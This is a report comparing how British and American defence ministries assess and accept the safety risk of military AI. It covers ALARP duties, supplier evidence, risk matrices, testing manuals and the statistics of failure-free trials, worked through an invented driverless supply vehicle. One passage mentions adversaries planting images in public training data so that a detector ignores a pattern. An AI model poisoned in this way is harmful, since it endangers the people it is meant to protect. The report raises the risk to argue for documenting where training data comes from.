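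Programmes can trade safety requirements against other requirements, such as speed or range. The remaining risk must still be ALARP and tolerable, although the ministry accepts that it may be higher when the equipment performs better. Teams can't trade away a legal requirement unless they have obtained an exemption. When they weigh a safety measure, they may count delay and operational effects as part of the sacrifice, along with money. An army could therefore argue against a very low speed limit because it would leave forward positions short of ammunition. The ministry wants teams to consult its economists before any such calculation, but it is not obvious how an economist should assign a monetary value to a late delivery.

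AI can be unpredictable and opaque, so the Ministry of Defence calls for a judgement on whether to use it in place of existing technology. Where an AI component carries a risk rated major or above, the team should record its reasons and get agreement at the appropriate level. The alternative to the learned detector might be a laser scanner that stops the vehicle for any obstacle. The scanner would also stop for bushes, but it would not need to recognise a kneeling soldier in order to stop for one.

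General safety policy supports the same conclusion. The Ministry of Defence ranks controls by how well they protect people: remove the hazard, replace it, isolate people from it, change how they work and, last, give them protective equipment. A fenced route therefore ranks well above reflective vests, even if the vests are cheaper and improve the detector's results.

Teams have the most freedom to do any of this early on because, according to the ministry, later fixes are fewer and more disruptive. Delay can also change the result of the ALARP test. Suppose the army in the invented example first considers the second sensor after five years of service, and the sensor still costs £3 million. Only five years of benefit remain, so the sensor would avert 0.45 deaths instead of 0.9. At the illustrative £2 million per death, that benefit is worth £900,000, and the ratio of cost to benefit rises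 from 1.7 to 3.3. With a factor of 3, the army could now refuse a sensor that it would have had to buy at the start.

### What the supplier has to show

The Ministry of Defence must have as much confidence in AI from an outside supplier as in AI it develops itself. It acknowledges that this is harder to achieve than with ordinary software, and that its teams may have to set up extra assurance capacity of their own where a supplier's evidence is inadequate.

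For a safety-related model, the team must require the supplier to show that it has suitable people, processes and experience, and to provide evidence for the safety argument. Few suppliers build everything themselves. A detector may use open-source code and a network that another company trained, and the supplier must then make a compelling case that these parts do not undermine confidence in the result. The origin of all training and test data must also be documented, partly because an adversary could have planted images in a public collection to make the detector ignore a particular pattern.

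The rules are weaker on what the ministry can access and own after the purchase. In its policies, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks good practice. The directive says only that contract conditions *should* consider continuing access to data and algorithms, and clear ownership of data, models and tests. A team could meet every compulsory requirement and still buy a detector without securing access to its data or algorithms. If that detector later missed a soldier in a sand-coloured smock, the army would have records of where the training images came from, but it might have no right to search those images for other sand-coloured smocks or to retrain the network with more.

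The Ministry of Defence's acquisition policy requires the senior responsible owner (SRO) to put safety requirements into the invitation to tender and give them appropriate weight when comparing bids. The contract must require compliance with the relevant defence safety standards and include safety performance indicators and incentives. These rules don't help much when Britain buys from another government, which may not release its safety information. If the product were an engine, the buyer could make up some of the gap by inspecting and measuring it, but inspecting a neural network's weights would reveal very little about the images used to train it.

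*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) treats the contract as a critical point because it determines what the supplier must prove and who is accountable for which failures. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study covers AI in military operations and excludes support functions such as logistics, but the buyer of a driverless supply vehicle faces the same questions. It recommends that governments publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols.

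That would be far more specific than the British directive. Published testing protocols and documentation rules would probably help both sides. A published error rate is harder to reconcile with ALARP, because the harm from an error depends on where the system operates. If the hypothetical fleet encountered a person 1,000 times a year instead of 10,000, the same detector would be expected to kill a tenth as many people. A detector that met the published rate could also still need improving if the improvement cost little.

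Some suppliers offer AI as a service and keep changing the model after delivery. Goussac and Boulanin point out that the buyer then doesn't get the fixed, finished product that traditional procurement assumes. The changes also leave the User unsure what the signature on the safety case report covers, and software updates cause the same problem.

### Finding the hazards and testing for them

Someone must analyse the hazards that using AI introduces, including, for machine learning, the ways data can fail, but the Ministry of Defence does not name who. In practice, the supplier or one of the ministry's delivery agents, such as Defence Equipment and Support, may do this work, while the SRO is accountable for the programme's overall safety.

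Any new hazard must then go back to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system, who turn it into a further requirement. This matters because the people who build a learned component often can't remove its hazards on their own. Suppose the analysis shows that few training images contain soldiers in sand-coloured clothing. The detector's developers can collect more images, but they can't guarantee that this will fix the problem. The vehicle's designers can require a lower speed on pale tracks, or a thermal camera, which doesn't depend on clothing colour.

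The analysis should also cover how people and other things around the system can be expected to behave, in peaceful conditions and under attack. Soldiers who learn that the vehicle always stops may start walking in front of it, which would make the invented figure of 10,000 encounters a year too low. An enemy might learn to stop the vehicle in the open by standing a dummy on the track.

Verification and validation must cover the whole operational design domain (ODD), including its boundaries and realistic edge cases, and the team must also show that the AI behaves safely on inputs from outside the domain. For example, a vehicle approved only for daylight needs some testing at dusk and in the dark to show that it stops or otherwise stays safe when the light fades, even though it doesn't have to deliver supplies at night. If the team tests on equipment that differs from the final version, such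 as a prototype with another processor, it must analyse the differences and deal with them.

These duties do not specify how much testing is enough. The ministry recommends but does not require that teams provide evidence that their verification and validation are sufficient, for example by measuring how much of the ODD the tests covered. Without such a measure, a User who saw only the total number of test runs could not distinguish 5,000 runs in flat midday light from 5,000 spread across different weather, terrain and clothing.

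Trials are dangerous too, and they take place before anyone has finished the main safety case. When the Ministry of Defence controls a trial, it requires the person accountable for the trial to own a separate safety case, which must show that the trial's risks are ALARP and tolerable. In the trial safety case, the team can rely on protections that the vehicle won't have in service, such as a safety driver with a stop button, but it must not carry them over into the main safety case.

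### Accepting the system into service

The SRO and the User must both agree before equipment is released into service. The SRO must be satisfied that the arrangements for safe operation are in place and that the User understands the remaining risks. The User must be satisfied that the equipment is safe to operate, that people have what they need to operate it safely, and that the remaining risks are acceptable. The Ministry of Defence requires the handover to leave time for any further trials the User needs before deciding. If the User has to be a duty holder, a more senior duty holder must formally appoint them first.

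The remaining risks must be tolerable as well as ALARP. To judge whether they are tolerable, the ministry asks whether wider society, and not only the people exposed, would accept them. A User might therefore have to refuse a vehicle whose risk was already ALARP.

The User can accept less than the full system. Equipment that can't meet every certification requirement may enter service with restrictions. If these are temporary, the User should check before it enters service that there is a funded plan to remove them. A first release of the supply vehicle might be limited to walking pace on one fenced track.

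Early, partial releases fit the ministry's wider aims. Goussac and Boulanin describe its 2024 Integrated Procurement Model, under which programmes are supposed to deliver a minimum usable version quickly and then improve it. The model allows at most five years for an equipment programme and three for a digital one. Suppliers may still find that slow. Representatives of the American defence technology companies Palantir and Anduril told the House of Commons Defence Committee that product timelines in the AI sector ran to weeks or months.

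The Ministry of Defence applies the same safety standard to faster procurement, at least on paper. Every version it delivers for use, interim or final, must meet all the relevant safety requirements or have an exemption, waiver or concession before anyone uses it. A minimum version may do less, but the safety case must fully support whatever it does. This is difficult in practice because each new version needs its own evidence. Goussac and Boulanin also note that the procurement model leaves unclear how the ministry's commitments on responsible AI fit into the shorter timetable.

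### When the evidence is too weak to use AI

Even a well-run programme may be unable to work out how safe its system is. The Ministry of Defence calls this "assurance risk", the risk from the assurance process itself. The typical causes it lists are imprecise requirements, weaker links between requirements and the finished software, excessive complexity, unpredictable individual actions, and behaviour that adapts over time. In some applications these will "simply present too much risk", and the ministry then forbids using AI.

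The prohibition covers uncertainty about the risk itself, which an ALARP calculation can miss. The second-sensor calculation in the previous section assumed a miss rate. Suppose instead that the tests can't show whether the hypothetical detector misses 1 person in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. Each of the 200 soldiers would face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 2,000 at the lower rate and 1 in 200 at the higher rate. The higher risk is five times the Health and Safety Executive's limit for workers. The User would not know whether the risk was in the region where ALARP applies, and comparing sensor prices would not resolve that.

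However, the ministry does not specify how much assurance risk is too much, and the rule does not name who decides. Risk owners presumably do, since they judge whether evidence is adequate. Two reasonable Users could disagree about whether the rule applied, even with the same test results. A design choice can sometimes avoid this disagreement. For example, a detector with frozen weights has less assurance risk than one that keeps learning in the field, because it does not change after testing.

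If the team can tolerate the assurance risk, it must match its effort to the harm that wrong outputs could cause. The ministry accepts some wrong outputs if the overall result is still acceptable. It also allows a team to argue that AI is no riskier than the person or equipment it replaces, a claim discussed later.

Goussac and Boulanin describe a dilemma for procurement agencies. They can wait until a system meets established safety standards, or revise the standards and look for performance measures that suit AI better. A ministry with an ALARP duty has less room to revise the standards. It can adopt new measures of a detector's performance, but these are only evidence, and the ALARP test would still apply to the risk.

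### The separate ethical rating

AI projects also receive an ethical risk rating, which is separate from the safety judgement. The Ministry of Defence uses five ratings, based on the impact and likelihood of harm, to decide how senior the approval must be. Projects rated critical or severe go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or exceptionally to ministers. Projects rated major need department-level oversight, for example from the committee that approves large investments. Projects rated moderate or minor stay with the part of the ministry that runs them, such as the Army. The ministry gives special attention to AI that contributes to the use of force and to novel or contentious uses.

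The rating determines who must approve the project, not whether the safety risk is ALARP. A minister could approve an autonomous weapon as ethically justified while its safety case still lacked a cheap and obvious safeguard for its own crew. The User would then have to insist on the safeguard. A personnel tool that discriminates between recruits might need senior ethical approval even though it endangers nobody's life. The two assessments overlap because physical harm also counts in the ethical one.

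The approval level depends on the residual risk, which assumes that the controls work, so a project that overestimates its controls can get less scrutiny. If the supply-vehicle team counts the second sensor's benefit, the invented figure for expected deaths over ten years falls from 1 to 0.1. The risk rating might then fall too, and a less senior person might approve the project. But that reduction depends on the sensor removing 90% of the misses, a claim that a more senior reviewer would want to question.

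Each major part of the ministry also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees how it adopts and governs AI. When an AI system moves from development into operational use, the directive requires the receiving officer to "understand and accept the risk of using the product". The User must accept the residual safety risk at about the same time. If a supply vehicle later killed someone, each might reasonably say that the other had accepted the relevant risk.

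The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on these senior officers' work, describes their task as making sure that suitable processes and routes for raising concerns exist. They do not test or certify systems, and they are not responsible for assuring individual ones. On that account, the safety judgement stays with the SRO and the User, and the senior officer's annual assurance statement covers an organisation rather than a particular detector.

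### How far practice has got

In a cover note to its AI directive, the Ministry of Defence calls the document "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. The directive also lets a team adapt requirements that its type of AI can't meet, provided that the team assesses and manages the extra risk. This flexibility does not relax the ALARP duty, so a team that skips one of the directive's tests still needs other evidence that the risk is ALARP.

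In the note, the ministry promised to develop more detailed guidance, Part 2, during 2024. In the meantime it circulated provisional material internally, including sets of assurance questions and good-practice case studies. It also committed to reviewing the directive at least every two years, so the November 2024 version is due for review by November 2026.

By October 2025, the Ministry of Defence had nominated senior officers in 17 organisations, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, and described its implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage". In just two paragraphs on assuring complex applications, the ministry recognises the importance of robust assurance for high-risk uses. Practical guidance for particular uses matters most to someone who has to sign a safety case for a learned detector, but the ministry says that turning high-level policy into such guidance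 "remains an ongoing task".

In their statements, all the officers identified a shortage of qualified and experienced staff as the most significant challenge. The AI directive had already noted in 2024 that the ministry had no set competency profiles for AI-specific roles. The shortage directly affects ALARP because a User without expert help can't tell a strong test report from a weak one, and nobody else makes the declaration later in the process.

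The officers also reported a "pressing need" for more consistent contract terms. The ministry expects duplicated work and lower quality where an organisation lacks the expertise to question a supplier. It encourages the officers to develop suitable terms with their commercial teams. It also suggests using the government's existing supplier questionnaires and "model cards", short documents that describe what a model is for and where it fails.

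All of this comes from the ministry itself. The report concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but it does not give the number of systems, an example of a project the ministry stopped because of assurance risk, or figures for test results or accidents. Its summary commits officials to carrying out "the report's recommendations", but the published text does not list them. Goussac and Boulanin, who drew on public documents, a workshop and interviews with officials, also found it difficult to establish how states put their commitments into practice when they buy military AI.

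A pilot launched in November 2025 may improve the evidence. According to Goussac and Boulanin, the Defence AI Centre set up the AI Model Arena with the British company Advai to measure AI models against the ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. A common test platform would make it easier to check suppliers' claims, and each project team would need fewer specialists. But the arena tests only models, and a safety case has to cover the whole system in its environment. For example, a model that detects people could score well in the arena and still be installed in a vehicle that brakes too slowly for its speed.

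Neither the AI directive nor the senior officers' report includes a worked ALARP argument for a learned component. Such an argument would start from a measured error rate, estimate the harm, compare the available safety measures and explain why adding the next one would be grossly disproportionate. The case studies that the ministry circulated internally may contain one, but a supplier outside the ministry has to work out from general policy what a User will accept.

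## How do ministries without an ALARP duty accept the risk of military AI?

The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) has no ALARP duty. Its programmes rate each hazard on a published scale, and the rating determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk, so a supplier can look up who has to accept it.

### The risk matrix

The scale comes from the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a 2012 system safety standard. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists the version amended in September 2023 as current. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a set of local safety rules dated 1 May, still cites the standard.

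A programme first puts each hazard in a severity category. A hazard is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability or put three people in hospital, marginal if it could cost someone a day's work, and negligible below that. The programme then estimates the probability and reads off the level of risk:

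| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

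The numbers in the first column are only guidance, but a programme has to document whichever numbers it uses.

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering, specifies which official can accept each level of risk. The programme manager can accept medium and low risks. Serious risks go to the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and high risks go to the component acquisition executive, the top buying official of a service such as the Army. (In November 2025 the department began replacing program executive officers with "portfolio acquisition executives".) A user representative equal in rank to the official accepting the risk must formally agree to any serious or high risk. The acceptance and any required agreement must come before the system exposes anyone to the hazard, including the crews who test it.

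Every level of risk in the matrix has someone who may accept it, so the matrix has no equivalent of HSE's unacceptable region. It also puts a hazard that could kill one person in the same column as a hazard that could kill a hundred.

### The supply vehicle in the matrix

The invented supply vehicle can kill a person its detector misses, so the hazard is catastrophic. Its probability depends on how the programme measures exposure, which the department allows it to do by the life of one item, miles driven, years of service or in other ways. The table below uses the report's invented figures and adds another, a fleet of 50 vehicles. The second sensor, from the earlier ALARP calculation, removes 90% of the misses for £3 million.

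| Exposure | Expected deaths, detector alone | Risk | Expected deaths with second sensor | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One encounter with a person | 1 in 100,000 | Serious | 1 in a million | Serious |
| One soldier for one year | 1 in 2,000 | Serious | 1 in 20,000 | Serious |
| One vehicle for ten years | 1 in 50 | High | 1 in 500 | High |
| The whole fleet for ten years | 1 | High | 1 in 10 | High |

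The same vehicle's risk is serious or high depending on the row, and a different official signs in each case. The standard's verbal definitions add to the ambiguity. For a fleet, "Occasional" means that the accident will happen several times, and "Remote" means that it is unlikely but can reasonably be expected. One expected death in ten years sounds more like "Remote", which would make the risk serious, but the numerical guidance for the same fleet makes it high.

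The second sensor would avert 0.9 deaths without changing any of the four ratings. The "Remote" row covers a thousandfold range of probability, so a programme can make a vehicle much safer and still need approval at the same level. But a small improvement that crosses a boundary would move the decision to a less senior official. With 200 vehicles instead of 50, for example, the sensor would reduce the risk per vehicle from high to serious.

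Under ALARP with a disproportion factor of 3, the army has to buy the sensor because its cost is not grossly disproportionate to the lives it saves. Under the American standard, which has no such rule, programmes should eliminate the hazard if possible and otherwise reduce the risk to the lowest acceptable level "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. The programme must record the possible safety measures and estimate what each would achieve, so the executive should know that the sensor exists. But the executive can decline the sensor and accept the high risk without having to show that £3 million was too much to pay.

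The decision is also less likely to reach a court, because the Supreme Court largely barred service personnel from suing the federal government over service-related injuries in *Feres v United States* (1950).

The American approach has two advantages. It needs neither a monetary value for a life nor a disproportion factor, both of which people can dispute, and it leaves decisions about the most serious risks to someone who isn't running the programme. In Britain, the senior responsible owner and the User make the ALARP judgement whatever the level of risk.

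However, the matrix rates each hazard separately, so a programme can keep a decision away from senior officials by splitting one hazard into several. Suppose the supply vehicle's team counted risk per encounter and split "fails to detect a person" into 20 equally likely hazards, such as kneeling soldiers, low sun and sand-coloured clothing. Each would have a probability of 1 in 2 million, which is a medium risk, and the programme manager could accept all 20.

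### Software needs more work as it gains control

The Department of Defense doesn't rely on the matrix alone for software. It reasons that the probability of failure of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and that historical data can't supply it. Programmes therefore also have to look at how much control the software has over the hazard. For a hazard that could kill, the requirements are:

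| Control that the software has | Minimum work |
|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing else can reliably step in | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| Semi-autonomous: an independent mechanism or an operator has time to step in | The same |
| Redundant: several independent safeguards cover each hazard | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth |
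| Influential: it informs an operator, who need not act on it to avoid an accident | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
| No safety impact | None |

The supply vehicle's detector is in the top row if only the detector can trigger the brakes. Adding one independent laser scanner would probably move it only to the second row, which requires the same work. A tool that tells an operator to act at once to prevent a death also belongs in the second row, so putting a person in the loop doesn't by itself reduce the work.

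The top row fits a learned component badly. The team could complete all the required code analysis without examining the weights, which are the main source of danger. However, testers can estimate a detector's miss rate from trials, while the standard treats such estimates as impractical for ordinary software.

Green, giving a personal view in a 2023 briefing, pointed out that the standard had no guidance on AI or machine learning and was being revised. DeLuca (2024) reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and scheduled six meetings to review them. The Air Force would publish revision F in increments if the reviewers recommended a new edition and the department approved it. The May 2026 Air Force rules still refer to revision E.

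If a programme skips the work in the top row, it has to record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of a high risk. Britain's Ministry of Defence forbids the use of AI when weak evidence leaves too much uncertainty, whereas in the United States a senior official can accept that uncertainty as another risk.

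The American standard has firmer requirements for access to information than the British directive, which only recommends considering data access in contracts. Under the American standard, the contractor and the government must both be able to use the hazard log, and the government gets rights to the data in it and to the analyses and test data that the contractor produces for the log. These rights might not cover images that a supplier used to train its detector years before the contract. The standard's closest equivalent to a British safety case report is a full written safety assessment, an optional task that is required only if the contract specifies it.

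Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a framework of explicit claims and evidence, described in the first section, that would bring American practice closer to a safety case. Their stated aim is to field AI quickly without overlooking critical risks, but programmes do not have to use the framework.

### The rules written for AI

The department's Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, covers autonomy in weapons. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must rigorously verify and validate weapons and test them realistically. For many autonomous weapons, senior officials must also approve the project before formal development and again before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that review if the military need is urgent. The directive would not apply to the supply vehicle unless the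 army armed it.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in force since 9 December 2024, does cover unarmed vehicles. It governs operational testing, which checks whether a system works in realistic military conditions, and it binds all parts of the department. Its most useful rule requires testers to keep a dataset that the developers never see, in addition to the three they share for training, tuning and checking the model. This independent set can't contain any example from the other three, and it must include new kinds of examples and allow for erroneous inputs. If the developers of the supply vehicle had never photographed a soldier in a sand-coloured smock, the independent set would give testers a chance to discover the problem before the vehicle entered service.

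Testers also have to evaluate the model inside the complete system, with its human operators, and consider how compressing the model to fit smaller hardware affects it. They must keep testing as the model changes and after the system enters service. These requirements don't specify how many misses are too many. Testers report on effectiveness, suitability and survivability, and evaluate safety as part of that work, but other officials decide what to accept.

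The manual does not apply to generative AI, which produces text, images or plans. It also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The department says it will add both when test procedures mature.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing while a system is still in development, and is guidance only. It starts from the premise that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. The models are sensitive and opaque, and developers' rapid changes to the system make it even harder to generalise from one test to the next. The department's remedies include involving testers from the start, writing testable requirements, and adding mathematical proof to physical trials.

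That difficulty affects the risk matrix because each row represents how often something will happen in future. A team that can't generalise from its tests can't be sure which row a risk belongs in. The guidebook mostly leaves the testers' role in risk management and safety engineering to later editions.

### Pressure for speed

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered it cut from 94 people to 46. Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law didn't require, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services' own test agencies, which run most of the trials, stayed in place. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision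 reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes properly.

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that called for an "AI-first" force. It set a target of making the newest commercial models available within 30 days of public release, and it listed testing and certification among the processes that could obstruct rapid fielding. A new board would meet monthly and could waive non-statutory requirements. Hegseth argued that moving too slowly is more dangerous than fielding AI that doesn't yet behave entirely as intended, because an adversary may field AI first.

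The argument can also be made under ALARP, since a British team can count delay and its military effects as part of the sacrifice. But the team has to make that case for a particular safety measure on a particular system, whereas the memorandum sets the balance in advance for the whole department.

The board could waive requirements in the AI test manual, Directive 3000.09 and the risk matrix because these are all department policy, but it cannot waive the operational testing that federal law requires for major programmes. The memorandum also pushes generative models and AI agents into use, which the test manual largely leaves out.

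The written rules do not show a general retreat from testing. The Air Force was still citing the risk standard in May 2026, and *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reported that the department had issued a new manual on cyber testing. The clearer change is that the central office has about half as many staff as before to check whether programmes follow the rules. The effect on any particular AI system is much harder to see from outside, partly because the same office reports on such effects.

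The US Navy's drone-boat trials show that rapid testing can involve accidents. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one boat had stalled during a test off California the previous month, and that another had hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. Rescuers recovered the support boat's captain from the water. Reuters attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The department then paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

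A Pentagon spokesperson described the tests as part of a competitive and iterative approach. This is partly reasonable, since a failed trial off California is far better than the same failure in combat. The accidents are also poor evidence about the effect of the cuts at the test office, which had happened only weeks before. But the captain could have drowned. Under the risk standard, an official should have accepted that risk before the tow began, provided that acceleration under tow had been identified as a hazard.

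### The European Defence Agency and NATO

The European Defence Agency, through which European Union states cooperate on military projects, published a non-binding white paper on trustworthy AI in defence in May 2025. It recommends that developers build in trustworthiness throughout a system's life, with attention to verification and validation, human factors, ethics and common standards. The EU's AI Act excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An EU member's army therefore accepts risk under its own national rules.

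In 2021, NATO members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. In February 2023, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board started work on a certification standard that would turn these principles into practical checks for companies and public bodies, and planned to finish it that year. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 still described an alliance-wide system for testing and evaluating AI as something to build.

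The principles are political commitments, and a NATO standard generally applies to a member's forces only if that member chooses to implement it. A certificate for the supply vehicle's detector could save an ally from repeating some of the tests, but a British User would still have to decide whether the risk was ALARP, and an American executive whether to accept it.

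## How much can testing and mathematical proof establish?

As the first section noted, the Ministry of Defence relies on testing to measure a learned component's overall risk when nobody can explain its individual decisions. This is sound in principle, because an army can count how often a detector misses people without knowing which weights cause the misses, just as a hospital can count bad reactions to a drug without knowing the chemistry. In practice, the army may not be able to run enough trials, and the number it needs depends on how low the miss rate has to be.

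### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a detector misses each person with probability *p*. It detects any one person with probability 1 − *p*, and if the encounters are independent, it detects *n* people in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who has seen *n* detections and no misses wants to rule out a miss rate of *p* or worse. At such a rate, the chance of a clean run would have been at most (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester therefore picks a confidence level *C*, such as 95%, and makes *n* large enough to bring that chance down to 1 − *C*:

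(1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms gives the number of failure-free trials:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

To show with 95% confidence that the hypothetical supply vehicle's miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999), or about 30,000, encounters without a miss. (At 95% confidence, the number of encounters needed is about 3 divided by the miss rate.) The fleet would need three years of service to meet that many people. Staging the encounters on a track at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours.

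The team needs about 7,000 clean encounters for 50% confidence and about 46,000 for 99%. The Ministry of Defence requires confidence "commensurate with the risk associated with failure" but gives no percentage, so two teams could follow the same rule and run very different tests.

A single miss also raises the number. The tester now has to rule out a result of no misses or one miss, so the equation becomes

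(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) = 1 − *C*

and *n* rises to about 47,000. With two misses it is about 63,000. The team should decide how many misses to allow before it starts. If it plans for 30,000 encounters, sees one miss and only then extends the test to 47,000, a detector at the limit gets two chances to pass. It would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, so the real confidence is about 92%.

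A confidence level of 95% means that a detector with a miss rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass the test only 5% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the detector is good enough. The test is harsh on the supplier, because a detector with that miss rate would meet the requirement but almost always fail. To have a 90% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss, the detector would need a miss rate of about 1 in 280,000, which is 28 times better than the contract requires.

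The result is also only an average. If 1% of the people in the test are kneeling, 300 of the 30,000 encounters involve kneeling people. Detecting all 300 would show only that the detector misses fewer than about 1 in 100 kneeling people. A duty holder would learn little from the overall figure about whether kneeling soldiers need extra protection, even though the test was large enough to support that figure.

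### What the formula assumes

The formula works only if the test encounters resemble those in service. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that testers must draw their cases at random from the operational profile, the actual mix of situations the system will meet. Driving around "randomly" does not do this. A later section covers how the mix in testing can differ from the mix in the field.

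This requirement conflicts with testers' good habit of looking for difficult cases. A track day devoted to low sun and sand-coloured smocks may find faults quickly, but its miss rate will not match the rate in service. The team can correct for this by reweighting the misses if it can estimate how common each condition is in service, though any error in that estimate carries over into the corrected rate. If low sun accounts for 2% of real encounters and 50% of test encounters, each low-sun miss in the test counts as 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04 of a miss.

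The trials also have to be independent. If a detector misses a person in one image, it may well miss the same person in the next. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 50 images in a five-second encounter, so a team could collect 30,000 images from 600 encounters and claim to have met the target. In the worst case, the team has only 600 trials, enough to support a miss rate of about 1 in 200. Using the same 30 volunteers a thousand times each causes a similar problem if misses depend mainly on people's build or clothing. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) count each decision by the software, rather than each sensor reading, as one trial, and still regard independence as approximate at best.

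The system has to stay the same throughout the test. Freezing the weights keeps the detector's software the same, but the hardware can still change, for example if the lens gets scratched. If the developers retrain the network after a miss, the count starts again because they have a different detector. A later section considers how much of the old evidence still applies after such a change.

Finally, the testers need a reliable way to recognise a failure. When the detector misses someone and nobody gets hurt, the vehicle's log shows an empty track. The testers therefore need a separate record of where people were, such as video checked by reviewers or data from position trackers carried by volunteers. If the reviewers notice only half the misses, 30,000 encounters with no recorded miss support a miss rate of 1 in 5,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.

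Recognising a false alarm can be harder still. If the vehicle brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking may still have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts use simulation to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, and caution that the answer depends on the simulation. Their own statistical method assumes that the labels are correct.

### The limits for very rare failures

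The supply vehicle's requirement is modest for safety engineering. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, the kind of requirement that aircraft controls have to meet. Such a system runs for an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Observing a single failure would take more than a million years on average with one copy under test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli were writing about conventional software, but their calculation treats the software as a black box, so it applies equally to a neural network.

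They also examined whether developers could save time by fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as developers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found similar diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it removes less of the risk.

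They also worked out what a long clean run is worth to someone with no other information. If a system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The chance of repeating the clean run is therefore only 50%. Testing supports short predictions much better than long ones. If the formula is applied to encounters instead of hours, a supply-vehicle detector with 30,000 clean encounters has a 97% chance of getting through the next 1,000 without a miss, but only about a 23% chance of getting through the fleet's 100,000 lifetime encounters without one.

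In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the formula above to driverless cars, using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without causing a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles an hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

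Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show an acceptable injury rate. Similarly, an army can test for misses instead of deaths. On the invented figures, 1 miss in 10 causes a death, so a test that counted only deaths would need ten times as many encounters. This reduction in testing depends on the 1-in-10 figure, which needs its own evidence.

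Kalra and Paddock point out that better vehicles are harder to assess, which complicates an ALARP argument. Suppose the army fits the second sensor, and the miss rate falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Showing the new rate directly would take about 300,000 encounters without a miss, but the whole fleet will have only 100,000 encounters in its ten years of service. The army could buy the right safety measure and retire the vehicles before anyone had shown that it worked as claimed.

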